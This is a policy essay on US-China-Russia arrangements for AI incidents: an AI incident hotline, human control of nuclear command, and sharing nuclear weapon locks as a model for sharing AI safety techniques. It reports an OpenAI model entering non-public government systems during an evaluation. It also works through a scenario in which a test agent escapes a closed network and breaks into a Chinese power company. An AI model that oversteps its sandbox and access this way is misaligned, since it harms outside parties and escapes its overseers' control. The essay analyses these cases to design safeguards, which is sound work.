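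Even a notice that reaches a government may not reach the people who need it. In January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had told the Russian government weeks before, but nobody passed the message to the radar crews, who reported a possible missile from a submarine. Aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase from which he could authorise a nuclear strike.

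American and Russian officials have already extended these arrangements to cover software. In 2013 they agreed that the centres could carry notices about dangerous activity in computer networks, and they added a telephone line between senior officials at the White House and the Kremlin. These measures were mainly meant to stop one side from mistaking an accident or a criminal's work for an attack by the other. On 31 October 2016, however, the Obama administration used the centres to protest about a deliberate operation, warning Russia against interfering in the US presidential election.

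### Unanswered calls to Beijing

The United States and China have had a link between their presidents since 1998 and a Defence Telephone Link between their defence ministries since 2008. Neither link has a list of events that oblige one side to call, and officials normally arrange calls beforehand.

Chinese officials have often been unwilling to talk to American officials when tensions rise. After the collision off Hainan in 2001, the US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, said it was hard to get Chinese officials to answer the phone when difficult issues arose. In August 2022 the Chinese government cancelled several sets of military talks in protest when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a call the same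 day, but his Chinese counterpart refused. Military contacts at that level resumed only after Biden and Xi met in California that November.

One explanation is bureaucratic. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) cites Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have chosen a response. That choice can take days, and junior officers have little freedom to act on their own in the meantime.

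Chinese officials also object on principle that a hotline would make it safer for American ships and aircraft to keep patrolling near China. They often compare the hotline to a seat belt that encourages a reckless driver to speed.

People sometimes take more risks when they feel protected. But silence would deter American patrols only if commanders sent fewer of them because they doubted that anyone in Beijing would pick up the phone, and the patrols continued after 2001 and after 2023. A hotline helps in the hours after a dangerous pass, not during the pass itself. In those hours both governments want to avoid a larger fight, and Chinese crews are in as much danger as American ones. Freeman's explanation seems to account for more of the silence, since a government that wanted to punish the United States could answer the phone and complain.

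The seat-belt argument is even weaker for an AI accident, because no company would let its software break into foreign computers just because a diplomat could apologise afterwards. But a Chinese official could fairly say that American notice of an accident is a poor substitute for making American companies test their models safely.

China is sometimes willing to notify other governments of missile launches. In October 2009 China and Russia agreed to tell each other about launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets, and in December 2020 they extended the agreement for ten years. China has no such agreement with the United States, but it gave the US some warning before it test-fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024. But Chinese officials tend to want a better political relationship before they accept a crisis mechanism, while American officials want the mechanism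 because the relationship is bad.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Washington

The United States and China used their trade talks to prepare for an AI channel. Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) reports that Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September 2026 to discuss trade and AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, the two sides had held their first AI dialogue within this round of trade consultations. This was a first only for the trade negotiators, since diplomats and White House security staff had already held AI talks in Geneva in 2024.

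Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September produced three results that bear on crises:

- a US-China dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue
- a channel through which the two governments would communicate about AI incidents
- an agreement to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two armed forces

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts on the dialogue and the channel, which match almost word for word. Both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits and use the phrase "bilateral communication channel". The White House wrote that the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council wrote "in November 2026". The American text uses "SI" throughout, where the Chinese text uses "AI". *China, U.S. agree to establish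 AI dialogue* (2026), the announcement by the state news agency Xinhua, also uses "AI", although the White House had reported an agreement on the name "SI".

The difference in names would matter if either government took "super intelligence" to mean only the most advanced models. A faulty autopilot on a naval drone is AI, but few people would call it super intelligence. The military memorandum might cover the drone instead. The Chinese foreign ministry announced the memorandum in a one-page statement with few details, according to the Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). An incident with a military hacking program could belong in either channel, and an official could lose an hour deciding which one to use.

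On 28 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun welcomed the dialogue with the United States but repeated that the UN should remain the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

### The November round

Bessent set out the American plans on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models before release and of keeping people in charge of them. He also said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, but six weeks after the Washington summit he still described the channel as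 something to be built. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports his warning that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China.

A week later, the governments had not announced a date for a separate meeting, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi then discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Reuters did not mention a separate session of the dialogue in its reports on the summit, so it is uncertain whether officials held the promised round, perhaps in private, or counted the presidents' conversation instead.

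The summit produced few concrete public results. Trump told NBC that he and Xi had not defined the "minimum guardrails" they both favoured, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent listed the understanding on human involvement in military decisions among the trip's main achievements. The Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two countries would draw up an action plan for their relationship but gave no details or timetable, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). None of these statements explained how the incident channel would work.

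Governments can agree to set up a channel and never open it. In June 2000 Presidents Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed a memorandum to create a joint centre in Moscow where American and Russian officers would share data on missile launches, but it never opened. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, told Reuters that Chinese officials now carry out their promises to the United States step by step, and the news agency's analysts think they hold back concessions to keep leverage. Chinese officials could easily treat the AI channel the same way. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

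### Threshold, staffing and the duty to respond

After the Washington summit, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments have not made clear what kind of incident would justify a message. Christopher LaRoche made a similar criticism in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article, the two countries lack shared criteria for when to send a notice and a common understanding of how to respond to one, so either could mistake a technical event for an attack. LaRoche cited the Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example of what crisis communication can do.

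Two events from 2026 show how hard the threshold is to set. In June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records. If the computers had been Chinese, Chinese officials would certainly have wanted to hear about the intrusion, but a rule that required serious damage would not have covered it.

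The other event harmed no computers. In the spring, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship, according to a CNN investigation described in Biddle (2026), *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*. An incident channel might have helped if an American official had used it to ask about the cargo. The 1971 agreement allows such questions, but the published descriptions of the AI channel mention only alerts.

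The history of the Washington-Moscow links suggests that the threshold for sending a notice should be factual. If the threshold is a "serious incident", an official has to judge how dangerous something is, as under the 1971 agreement, and will be tempted to decide that it is not dangerous enough. It might be better to require a notice when a model under one country's control has entered a computer system in the other country without permission. Companies would need to exclude trivial cases, such as an agent that guesses a password to a shopping site. Some unimportant notices would still get through, but they would give the staff practice. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) likewise urges the two governments to form a habit of talking before they face an emergency.

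The governments have not said who would answer. Because the talks began under the trade consultations, the obvious candidates are the US Treasury and the Chinese commerce ministry, but neither is well suited to monitoring computer security around the clock. A channel run by trade officials could also suffer if the two countries quarrelled over tariffs, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. China's foreign ministry assigns AI to its arms control department, Baptista and Chen report, whereas American responsibility is spread across the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies.

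The two governments could split the duty to respond into two parts. A duty officer would have to confirm within an hour that a message had arrived and had gone to the people defending the affected network. The political reply could come later. This would suit the Chinese system as Freeman describes it, because the officer could acknowledge the message without getting permission or judging what the incident meant.

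Governments may also learn of AI incidents late or not at all, a difficulty the nuclear centres never had because each government gave advance notice of its own missile launches. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, points out that private companies run the most advanced AI research, that the United States regulates them lightly, and that some recent break-ins became known only because the companies reported them. Al-Sayed concludes that a channel modelled on the nuclear centres would be pointless without regulation, which goes too far because OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed several incidents. But some of these disclosures came months after the event, and a government cannot send prompt notice of an incident it has not heard about.

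### An AI agent breaks in: the first day

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent on a hacking exercise, inside a network that its engineers believe is closed. The agent finds a route to the internet. It then breaks into the computers of an electricity company in Guangdong to look for information that would help it finish the exercise.

In the first hour, the electricity company's security staff see an intruder moving towards the systems that control substations. The traffic comes from rented servers in the United States. This looks to the staff like preparation for sabotage, and they alert the Chinese authorities.

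In the second hour an alarm goes off at the American company, and an engineer shuts the agent down. The staff in Guangdong see the activity stop, but they can't tell whether the intruder has left or has finished planting something.

By the fourth hour the engineers have worked out where the agent went. They tell their managers, who call the lawyers. The federal government's rules for such companies are largely voluntary, so the managers can largely choose when to call it. In this example they call in the sixth hour, but a company worried about its share price might wait a week.

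In the eighth hour an American duty officer sends a first notice. It would need to contain:

- when the intrusion began and when the engineer stopped the agent
- which internet addresses the agent used, and which Chinese machines it entered
- the name of the company, what it was testing, and a statement that no US agency ordered the intrusion
- whether any copy of the agent could still be running
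- what the Americans do not yet know, and when they will write again
- an engineer whom the Chinese side can call

Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a similar military hotline for AI incidents. As Baptista and Chen describe it, one government could use the hotline to tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. At the eighth hour, the honest description would be unauthorised and under investigation. If an American official called the operation a harmless accident and had to correct this the next day, China would have less reason to trust the hotline in the next incident.

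In the ninth hour, a Chinese duty officer acknowledges the notice and sends the addresses to Guangdong. By the twelfth hour, the security staff have matched them against their own records and found one machine they had missed. After a day, the American side explains in a second notice how the agent got in and lists any files it copied.

Chinese officials would have good reason to doubt all this, because a government whose spies had been caught could also blame a runaway test, and no document can prove that nobody gave an order. US officials would also doubt a Chinese explanation. According to AsiaOne, Bessent spoke on 20 November of "dangerous" Chinese models already being used in cyberattacks, and an official who believes that will be slow to accept that a Chinese model broke in by mistake.

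The notice can reduce the doubt if it reveals information a spy would want to keep secret. An intelligence agency wants to be able to reuse its way into a network. If an American notice revealed the security flaw, the stolen passwords and a compromised machine the Chinese staff had not found, they could shut off all three means of access at once. They could also check every detail against their own records. It would also help if the notice arrived before they complained, and if the activity had stopped at the time stated in the notice.

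These disclosures also carry risks for an honest sender. American power companies' software may have the same flaw, so the United States would want to repair its own systems quickly. The company would also reveal something about what its model can do. A dishonest sender, meanwhile, could give up the access and keep whatever its agency had already copied. A notice is therefore more convincing as evidence against sabotage, which requires continued access, than against theft, which may be over before anyone sends a message.

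## Human control over the use of nuclear weapons

A nuclear missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine could land in less than fifteen minutes, so a president has little time to decide how to respond. Armed forces would like to use software to save some of that time. The American, British, French and Chinese governments have all said that a person will still decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Russia has made no comparable statement.

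### Where AI could enter

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, computers and communications a state uses to detect an attack and order the use of nuclear weapons. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie et al., 2023) describes two demands on it. The weapons must always be available when the proper authority orders their use, and they must never go off otherwise. Measures that serve one demand often hurt the other. An extra lock, for example, makes an unauthorised launch less likely but makes it more likely that a surprise attack could prevent retaliation.

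AI could take over work at five stages:

- Early warning: software could sort signals from satellites and radars and judge whether a flash is a missile launch.
- Analysis: it could combine intelligence from many sources to estimate whether an enemy is preparing to attack.
- Advice: it could draw up a list of possible responses, with a forecast of what each would lead to.
- Communications: it could route orders around damaged links and look for signs of tampering.
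- Launch: it could issue the order itself when certain conditions are met.

Wehsener and colleagues point out that nuclear command systems in the United States and elsewhere have contained forms of AI since the Cold War, so a demand to keep AI out of them altogether would come decades too late.

Newer systems learn from examples, but few exist. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, warns that a model might do well in simulations but struggle in real operations. An enemy could also corrupt the training data so that the model ignores a particular threat, and the owner might discover this only in a crisis.

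Experts disagree about how leaders would treat advice from AI. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, worries about automation bias, the habit of trusting a computer over one's own judgement. His Arms Control Today editorial, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), says that leaders under stress are especially prone to it. But when Wehsener and colleagues ran a tabletop exercise, the players trusted human advisers more than software and tended to discount its output. Many of the policymakers in the study knew little about AI, and people who use it every day may be less wary. Either tendency could do harm, because a leader might believe a false warning or dismiss a true one.

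The danger also depends on how engineers fit the software into the rest of the system. According to CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), the most important factors are what role people keep, whether the AI becomes a single point of failure, and whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. A false alarm in 1983 shows why the first two matter.

### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, where officers monitored the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The computers reported the launch of one American missile, then four more, and gave the warning their highest reliability rating. A mistake was especially dangerous that month because Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people, and relations with the United States were at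 their worst in years.

Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new satellites. Ground radars, which could not detect missiles below the horizon, needed several more minutes to check the warning, and they found nothing. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of rocket engines. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for gaps in his logbook.

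Petrov kept a false report from reaching tired and suspicious leaders as a confirmed attack. Popular accounts often say that he saved the world, but the evidence does not go that far, because he had no authority to launch anything and the generals above him might also have waited for radar confirmation.

Better software might have prevented the episode, since a model trained on enough satellite images could learn to recognise sunlight on clouds. Its training would not necessarily have covered what Petrov knew about how wars start. An engineer could program Petrov's reasoning as a rule to discount warnings of small attacks, but an enemy who learned of the rule could begin with a small attack aimed at the leadership. A second kind of sensor provided more dependable protection that night because it did not share the satellites' weakness.

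### Perimeter and Poseidon

The Soviet Union also prepared for the opposite failure, a real attack that kills the leaders before they can respond. It built a system called Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand. Perimeter relies on command rockets, which carry a radio transmitter instead of a warhead. These rockets fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to missile units whose ordinary communication links no longer work. In a test in November 1984, the signal from a command rocket launched a long-range missile near Baikonur. Perimeter went on duty in 1985, and in 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, confirmed that it still existed.

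The steps before Perimeter's command rockets launch are less certain, because the public account comes mainly from retired Soviet officers. By their account, the leadership switches the system on during a crisis. Sensors then monitor for the light, shock and radiation of nuclear explosions on home soil. If they detect these signs and the links to the General Staff have failed, a small crew in a deep bunker gains the authority to launch the command rockets. On this account, Perimeter is semi-automatic, because people take the last step. The officers say that Soviet planners considered a version without a crew and rejected it. Other reports claim that Perimeter can run with nobody in the bunker or that Russia has added modern AI to it, but no good public evidence supports either claim.

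Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear communications, argued that Perimeter made war less likely because a leader who knew that retaliation was assured could wait for radar confirmation instead of firing on a doubtful warning. The argument has some force, but it depends on the sensors working properly during a nuclear attack.

Poseidon is a very large torpedo with a nuclear reactor and a nuclear warhead. Russian television showed a drawing of it in 2015, apparently by accident, and Putin announced it in 2018. In October 2025 he said that a submarine had launched one and that its reactor had started. Its performance is known only from reports. Early ones said the warhead had a yield of up to 100 megatons, while the state news agency TASS later reported two megatons.

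Radio waves hardly penetrate deep water, so Poseidon would probably have to find its own route once under way. If it travelled 10,000 kilometres at 100 kilometres an hour, near the low end of the reported speeds, the voyage would take about four days. A war could end in that time, and Russia has not said whether anyone could recall the weapon.

### From separate statements to Lima

The British government said in June 2022 that politicians would keep control of its nuclear weapons whatever AI it used in its strategic systems. In a joint paper for that summer's review of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, Britain, France and the United States promised to keep people involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The American nuclear posture review that October repeated the commitment and applied it to decisions both to start and to end nuclear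 use.

American officials then tried to bring in China. Before Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023, the South China Morning Post reported that the two leaders would pledge to keep AI out of nuclear command. At the meeting, they agreed only to hold talks on AI. In May 2024, Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly urged China and Russia to match the Western promise. At the AI talks in Geneva later that month, the Chinese delegation complained about American technology restrictions. In July, China broke off separate talks with the United States on nuclear risks.

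On 16 November 2024 in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published the sentence. They reached this agreement despite a quarrel that had stopped ordinary nuclear diplomacy four months earlier, which is good evidence for Perry World House's view that concern about AI can help the two governments make progress on nuclear issues while ordinary diplomacy is stalled.

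The Lima sentence is also narrower than the 2022 Western text. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the Western text also covers the actions that inform that decision and carry it out. The warning that Petrov received would fall under the Western text but not clearly under the Lima sentence, which China accepted.

### Why nuclear states rejected resolution 80/23

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), takes note of the Lima statement and urges other governments to make similar ones. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution, although several had already endorsed its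 main principle.

Their stated reasons differed. According to RSIS, Russia said the nuclear-weapon states should discuss the matter among themselves before it went to the General Assembly. Britain, France and the United States objected that the resolution left out AI's possible benefits for nuclear command. China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan said the resolution described the risks too narrowly and did not account for how much nuclear states differ in how they run their forces and what they disclose.

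The Western objection is accurate. The resolution mentions possible benefits of AI only for verifying disarmament. Software that recognised a missile launch a minute sooner would give a president another minute to think, and the text does not mention this. But the gap was in the preamble, and governments often vote for resolutions even when they would have written the preamble differently.

The operative paragraphs probably troubled the nuclear states more. The General Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of entire command, control and communications systems, which involve much more than the decision to launch. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies for applying this principle and to explain in international forums how they apply it, without harming their security. A government can accept that a person must make the launch decision but still refuse to tell 192 others how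 its warning computers work. RSIS concludes that the nuclear states wanted to avoid the expectations that even a non-binding text can create.

The American vote was also consistent with Trump's aim of dominance in AI, according to Klare (2025) in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United States opposed a wider resolution on military AI in the same session. The nuclear resolution still put the subject on the General Assembly's agenda for the following year, so the nuclear states cannot easily limit the discussion to themselves.

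### The Shenzhen meetings

On 11 November 2026, the South China Morning Post published another hopeful report, citing sources who said that China, Russia and the United States were discussing a joint commitment to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026), which summarised the report, the war in Ukraine and North Korea's weapons had largely dropped off the agenda for the leaders' meeting. The negotiators were looking for something all three countries might agree on.

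Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher at IMEMO, an institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences, doubted it. He told Lenta.ru that the subject already received too much attention and that working talks at the UN were enough for now. He said that nobody was ready for serious transparency, and that well-meaning slogans raised more questions than they answered while the technology was changing so fast. He also found the newspaper's report implausible because one of its sources had said that China was offering to discuss nuclear transparency, and he thought China had never shown interest in that subject.

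He was right about the outcome. The leaders' joint declaration of 19 November, which the United States agreed to and both the Kremlin and Xinhua published, does not mention AI. Apart from the dialogue on nuclear risks, which is also to cover proliferation, its only nuclear paragraph repeats Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

Putin said the same day that the leaders had talked about AI. A week later, according to the Russian agency Prime, he said that the wider Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen had discussed broad international cooperation on using AI. In neither remark did he describe an agreement or mention nuclear command. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026) reports that Xi proposed eventually eliminating nuclear weapons and that Trump replied it was "very hard"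 for a country to give them up. Analysts quoted in AFP's *Xi-Putin-Trump summit* (2026) called the meeting light on substance but highly symbolic.

Trump and Xi also met separately, and Bessent described that meeting to CNBC the next day, AsiaOne reported. He said the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that super intelligence makes. He then said super intelligence should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved. The first statement covers every military decision, while the other two cover only major ones, a difference that would matter for a ship with automatic defences.

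The Chinese account confirms none of the versions. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) presents the call for coordination and human control as Xi's own view and does not mention military or nuclear uses. The longer Chinese-language version adds that Trump named super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation. Both versions say the two sides agreed on the plan for an action programme on the wider relationship.

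The Lima sentence remains the firmest thing that the United States and China have said together about AI and nuclear weapons. Both governments published the same sentence after Lima, but after Shenzhen only an American official, Bessent, spoke of a military understanding, in three different wordings. He may well have described the conversation correctly, since Xi could have agreed in the room and Chinese officials could have left the point out of their text. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

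### What the promise forbids, and what it leaves open

Some wordings cover more of the command system than others. The table applies three of the wordings to five situations. Lawyers could dispute several of the answers because none of the texts defines human control.

| Situation | Biden-Xi statement, 2024 | Western wording, 2022 | UN resolution, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software orders a launch and no person decides | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
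| Software alone reports an attack, and a president orders a reply | Allowed | Probably ruled out, because the report informs the decision | Ruled out |
| Software writes the list of responses from which a president chooses | Allowed | Allowed if people take part in preparing it | Allowed if people oversee it |
| A leader approves in advance a launch that sensors will trigger | Unclear | Probably ruled out | Ruled out |
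| A crew launches a weapon that nobody can call back | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Perimeter, as the retired officers describe it, would probably satisfy the Lima wording because a crew makes the final choice. A version without the crew might not, although the country that owned it could say that its leader had decided when he switched it on. Poseidon would satisfy all three wordings if an officer ordered its launch, even if the war ended while it was still crossing the ocean.

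None of the wordings covers conventional weapons that threaten nuclear ones. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones attacked Russian air bases and destroyed bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine's security service said some of the drones could continue under AI guidance if they lost their signal. Russia did not treat the raid as the start of a nuclear war. A similar raid on early-warning radars during a war between nuclear powers might look like preparation for a first strike, even if a machine had selected the target for different reasons.

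Human control can also become a formality. A president with six minutes, one warning and a computer-made list of three options is in control only in the sense that he could refuse. The false AI-written report of spring 2026 led American forces to prepare to intercept a Chinese ship even though people were in the loop throughout.

The promise of human control is easy to make because presidents and party chiefs do not want to give a machine their most important power, and generals dislike weapons that might go off without an order. Congress, for its own reasons, wrote a similar principle into American law in December 2024. No government had to dismantle anything to make the promise, and perhaps Russia would not have to either.

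A promise to keep humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons is almost impossible to verify. Command systems are among a nuclear state's most secret systems, and opening them to inspectors might reveal weaknesses that an enemy's hackers could exploit. Inspectors who were given access could confirm that an officer sits at a console with a key, but not whether the officer would ever question the information on the screen. Engineers could also change the software soon after the inspection.

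Countries may follow a rule that nobody can check if none of them gains by breaking it. That seems to be the case now, but it might change. The country that felt weakest would be the most tempted to automate the decision to launch, and the other two could not tell whether it had. The Soviet planners who considered a crewless Perimeter were afraid of losing their leaders in the first minutes of a war. China has a smaller arsenal than its rivals and faces accurate American missiles and the planned Golden Dome shield. The Pentagon believes that China is preparing to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, which would leave its leaders very little time to decide.

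Stefanovich's complaint about slogans is fair if governments do nothing beyond the Lima promise of human control. The more likely dangers come from using AI in early warning and in advising leaders, which the promise does not cover. A public promise can also make leaders feel that they have dealt with the problem, and it does little to reassure a rival who suspects cheating.

But the promise is useful at home. An officer who thinks a proposed system leaves people too small a part can cite his president's own words, and a contractor has to explain how the design complies. Breaking the promise would require a secret decision that many people would have to know about. Governments will also find it easier to give up an automatic launch system before anyone has built one and made a career of running it. These benefits are modest, but the promise has almost no drawbacks, so it would be foolish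 to refuse them.

### From a sentence to working talks

Kimball considers keeping a human in the loop necessary but insufficient, because states have no agreed definitions or rules for applying the principle. He would begin with a formal, ideally binding commitment by the major nuclear powers. He also proposes technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. More ambitiously, he suggests that states move away from plans for prompt retaliation and declare that nuclear weapons serve only to deter nuclear attack. Both steps would change how the three countries expect to fight, and disputes much older than AI make them difficult to negotiate.

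Other proposals concern work by officials and experts. On the eve of the Shenzhen summit, Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) said that clear instructions from the leaders to start talks among diplomatic, political and military experts would be a significant outcome. The promised dialogue has no date or named officials, so the leaders delivered perhaps half of this. CNAS wants the United States to work out exactly when and how people must take part in each nuclear-related process. American officials could do this on their own, and would need to before negotiating on the subject.

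Perry World House launched a project in November 2026 to find near-term and longer-term measures, with particular attention to what the Chinese government might accept. Its researchers argue that private companies, which negotiators usually regard as a complication, could make an agreement easier. Because so much military AI has commercial origins, some of the standards and tests for it are already public, and diplomats could refer to those in an agreement without asking anyone to describe a secret programme. The argument is stronger for general reliability testing than for early warning, where the data and tests belong to the armed forces.

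The first working talks could deal with matters that reveal little. Officials could agree on what counts as a decision to use nuclear weapons, and on whether a leader can make that decision in advance. Each government could declare that it will not present a single AI system's warning to its president as a confirmed attack unless a separate kind of sensor supports it. The governments could also promise to report a serious false alarm afterwards over the existing hotlines, as the 1971 accidents agreement already obliges the United States and Russia to do in some cases. A rival could not verify the rule about sensors, but every government has reason to follow it because a false alarm would endanger its own country first.

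The choice of forum will decide whether Russia takes part. Russia is not part of the US-China dialogue on AI. The nuclear dialogue promised in Shenzhen includes all three countries, but the promise did not mention AI. Russia said it opposed the UN resolution because nuclear-weapon states should discuss the matter among themselves first. American and Chinese diplomats could therefore propose AI in command systems as an early topic for the nuclear dialogue, with the Lima sentence as the first text to discuss. If Russia signed, it would be the third government to make that promise, and if it refused, that would at least show that its objection had never been about the forum.

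## Sharing safety techniques, from nuclear weapon locks to AI testing

Since the 1960s, the United States has relied on coded locks called permissive action links to stop a rogue officer or a thief from using a nuclear weapon. A leader's promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons does not prevent this. American officials were content for the Soviet Union to learn about the locks, because a Soviet weapon fired without orders would have killed Americans. The same reasoning could apply to techniques that make AI safer, but many of these also make AI more capable.

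### How the lock works

A permissive action link interrupts the circuit that arms a nuclear weapon until someone enters the right code. The soldiers who guard the weapon receive the code through the chain of command only with the order to use it, so an officer who wants to start a war on his own cannot arm the weapon. Early locks were electromechanical switches with short combinations. Later ones have longer codes, shut down after several wrong guesses and sit deep inside the weapon, where anyone trying to bypass them would probably wreck the weapon.

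Other devices, not the lock, are meant to prevent an explosion in a fire or a plane crash. The lock also does not stop a president from using the weapon, because a president can release the codes.

American concern began with weapons based in allied countries. In late 1960 members of Congress toured NATO bases in Europe and found American bombs aboard allied aircraft, with little more than one American sentry to prevent an unauthorised take-off. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe.

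### What the Soviet Union learned

That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech in Michigan. Accounts differ on what else reached Moscow. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), relying on research by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, reports that the United States shared basic designs, which were simple enough to explain without giving away weapon secrets. An article from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) mentions only an American offer to share the locks. Neither account describes a delivery of working hardware.

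Soviet engineers mostly needed to know the principle behind coded locks for nuclear weapons. A good combination lock stays secure even if a burglar knows how it works, because he still needs the combination. In the early 1960s the Soviet government relied mainly on separate guards who kept warheads away from missiles and aircraft. It later introduced coded locks. It is uncertain how much the Americans influenced this, since Soviet leaders had their own reasons to worry about disobedient officers.

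Later locks were harder to share because engineers had built them into the warhead, so explaining the lock meant explaining part of the weapon. The Clinton administration reportedly declined to share them when China showed interest in the 1990s. After 2001 the United States spent nearly $100 million helping Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons, with equipment such as helicopters and night-vision goggles, but did not share the locks. Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons. A country can avoid that risk by building its own lock from a published idea, as the Soviet Union could.

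### Securing Russian warheads after 1991

When the Soviet Union collapsed, it left thousands of nuclear weapons in four new countries, and some of the guards went unpaid. In late 1991 Congress approved a programme sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar to help secure and dismantle the weapons. The United States paid for armoured blankets, safer rail cars, storage containers, fences and alarms. Scientists from the American and Russian weapons laboratories, who had spent their careers competing with each other, began working together on protecting uranium and plutonium. By 2013 the programme had helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads.

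The Russian armed forces did not want Americans in their warhead stores, so they sometimes let the Americans confirm the work only from photographs. Critics in Congress argued that American money for fences left the Russian government with more of its own money for new missiles.

The work shrank in stages. The main agreement expired in June 2013, and the two governments replaced it with a narrower one that left out the Russian defence ministry. In December 2014 Russian officials told their American counterparts that they would end most of the remaining joint security work inside Russia, although the risk of theft had only fallen, not disappeared. By then Russia could pay for its own security, and its officials disliked the inspections and the appearance of dependence. The dispute over Russia's annexation of Crimea that March had also removed most of the remaining goodwill.

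The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, points out that the superpowers reached many of their nuclear agreements during periods of intense distrust and even active conflict. Unlike McNaughton's speech, which could not be taken back, the post-1991 programme needed visits, contracts and money every year, and either government could stop it at any time.

### When a safer weapon is a more usable one

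A lock makes a nuclear weapon less likely to go off without an order, but a government that trusts its locks may also keep more weapons on alert, with warheads moved out of central storage and mounted on missiles. Military AI presents the same problem. In *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers* (2019), a CSET policy brief, Imbrie and Kania warn that cooperation on safety could make machine learning more reliable and so help rivals put it into weapons faster.

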